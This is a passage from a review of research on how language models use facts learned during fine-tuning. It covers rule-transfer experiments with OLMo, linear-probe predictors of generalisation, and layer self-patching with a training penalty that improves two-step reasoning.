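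To test whether a model can draw further conclusions from a newly learned fact, researchers invented a rule that no model could have learned from the web. The rule paired each city with an animal, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained OLMo on both kinds of statement about one group of people, then only on "dax" statements about new people. OLMo had to infer the new people's animals.

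The model did this far better when the first stage had presented the facts before their implications, or mixed the two, than when all the implications came first. It had learned the first group's statements in all three cases, so the order affected what it could do with later facts. The minimum-norm theory doesn't predict this effect of order, because it assumes the model trains on all the data together. The implications-first model still generalised slightly, for reasons Feng and colleagues could not identify.

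A second experiment moved the learned rule from one model to another. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a model on the facts, for example that John Doe has the relation "dax" to Tokyo.
2. Train it further on the implications, and record how the weights change during this step only.
3. Train another copy of the original model on the same people with their cities reassigned.
4. Add the recorded weight change to this second copy.

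The second copy would give each person their old animal if the weight change contained only memorised animals, but the animal matching their new city if it contained a way to get from a stored city to an animal. After the transfer, the average rank of the animal matching the new city improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the researchers recorded the weight change from a model trained on the implications without first learning the facts. Adding that change gave an average rank of 8.38 for the new animals and 0.43 for the old ones, so it had mainly transferred memorised answers. The original transfer also carried over some memorisation, with an average rank of 3.30 for the old animals.

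This is the most direct evidence that earlier training determines how a model can use a fact learned in fine-tuning, because the second copy had the same facts before and after the transfer but could use them only afterwards. Feng and colleagues found similar effects in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. However, they simulated pre-training with a short extra stage, and the models often drew conclusions only at certain learning rates.

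### Which known facts a new relation can build on

Pre-training also leaves some facts in a more usable form than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if it supports learning beyond recall of the fact itself, and inert if it doesn't. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent. After fine-tuning on examples such as "Paris → crab", the model had to infer that Munich also goes with the crab, without any mention of continents.

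They repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read each relation's answers from the subjects' internal vectors. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with accuracy on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's own recall of the original facts correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were in web text.

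This extends Allen-Zhu and Li's result with linear probes from invented biographies to real facts. Part of the correlation is expected, since both measures test whether a few labelled subjects are enough to classify the others. But the errors also suggest that the two measures have a shared basis. When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated it back to the original answer it stood for. That answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for the subject in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled among subjects. For the original model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

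### Facts in layers where the model can't use them

A conclusion that needs two new facts is harder still to draw. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts. The original models could recall at most about 6% of these facts. One model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers tested it by asking which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos.

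Models memorised the separate facts within a few epochs but rarely combined them. To find out whether the necessary information was present, Dai and colleagues used self-patching. They ran the two-step question, saved the vectors at the starting entity ("embryo") in one layer, and ran the same question again with those vectors inserted at a different layer. They tried all pairs of layers. The method adds no new information, since the vectors come from the same model and the same prompt. These are results for the biomedical facts:

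| Model | Single facts recalled | Two-step questions right | Right with the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

Across six models and both subject areas, patching raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the best layers. Some of the gain may come from disturbing the model at all, since inserting vectors from an unrelated fact raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy to 19.4%. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised it to 39.0%, so writing out the intermediate answer achieved much of what patching did.

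The most useful patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that support direct recall but that the model doesn't use when reasoning. Moving a late vector back would help if the model identifies IGFBP3 only near the top of the network, where too few layers remain to look up the drug. The success of early vectors is harder to explain, since patching them forward skips layers.

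They also repeated the scan after each epoch and describe two facts in detail. Soon after the model had memorised each fact, some patches began to work, and the range of layers where they worked grew with more training. For one fact, the range grew until the model could answer without a patch, but for the other it stopped growing before that point, probably because the model already gave the trained answer with near certainty and the loss had almost no gradient left.

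This suggested a change to the training itself. Dai and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the entity's vector halfway up the network towards its vector three quarters of the way up:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{\|h_{\text{middle}} - h_{\text{late}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{late}}\|^2}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The late vector is a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the layers up to the middle one. The training data contained only single facts, not two-step questions. With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen2.5 models and rose by about a fifth in two LLaMA-3.2 models, while recall of the single facts stayed the same. Applying the penalty to the tokens before the entity, or between two late layers, helped little or not at all.
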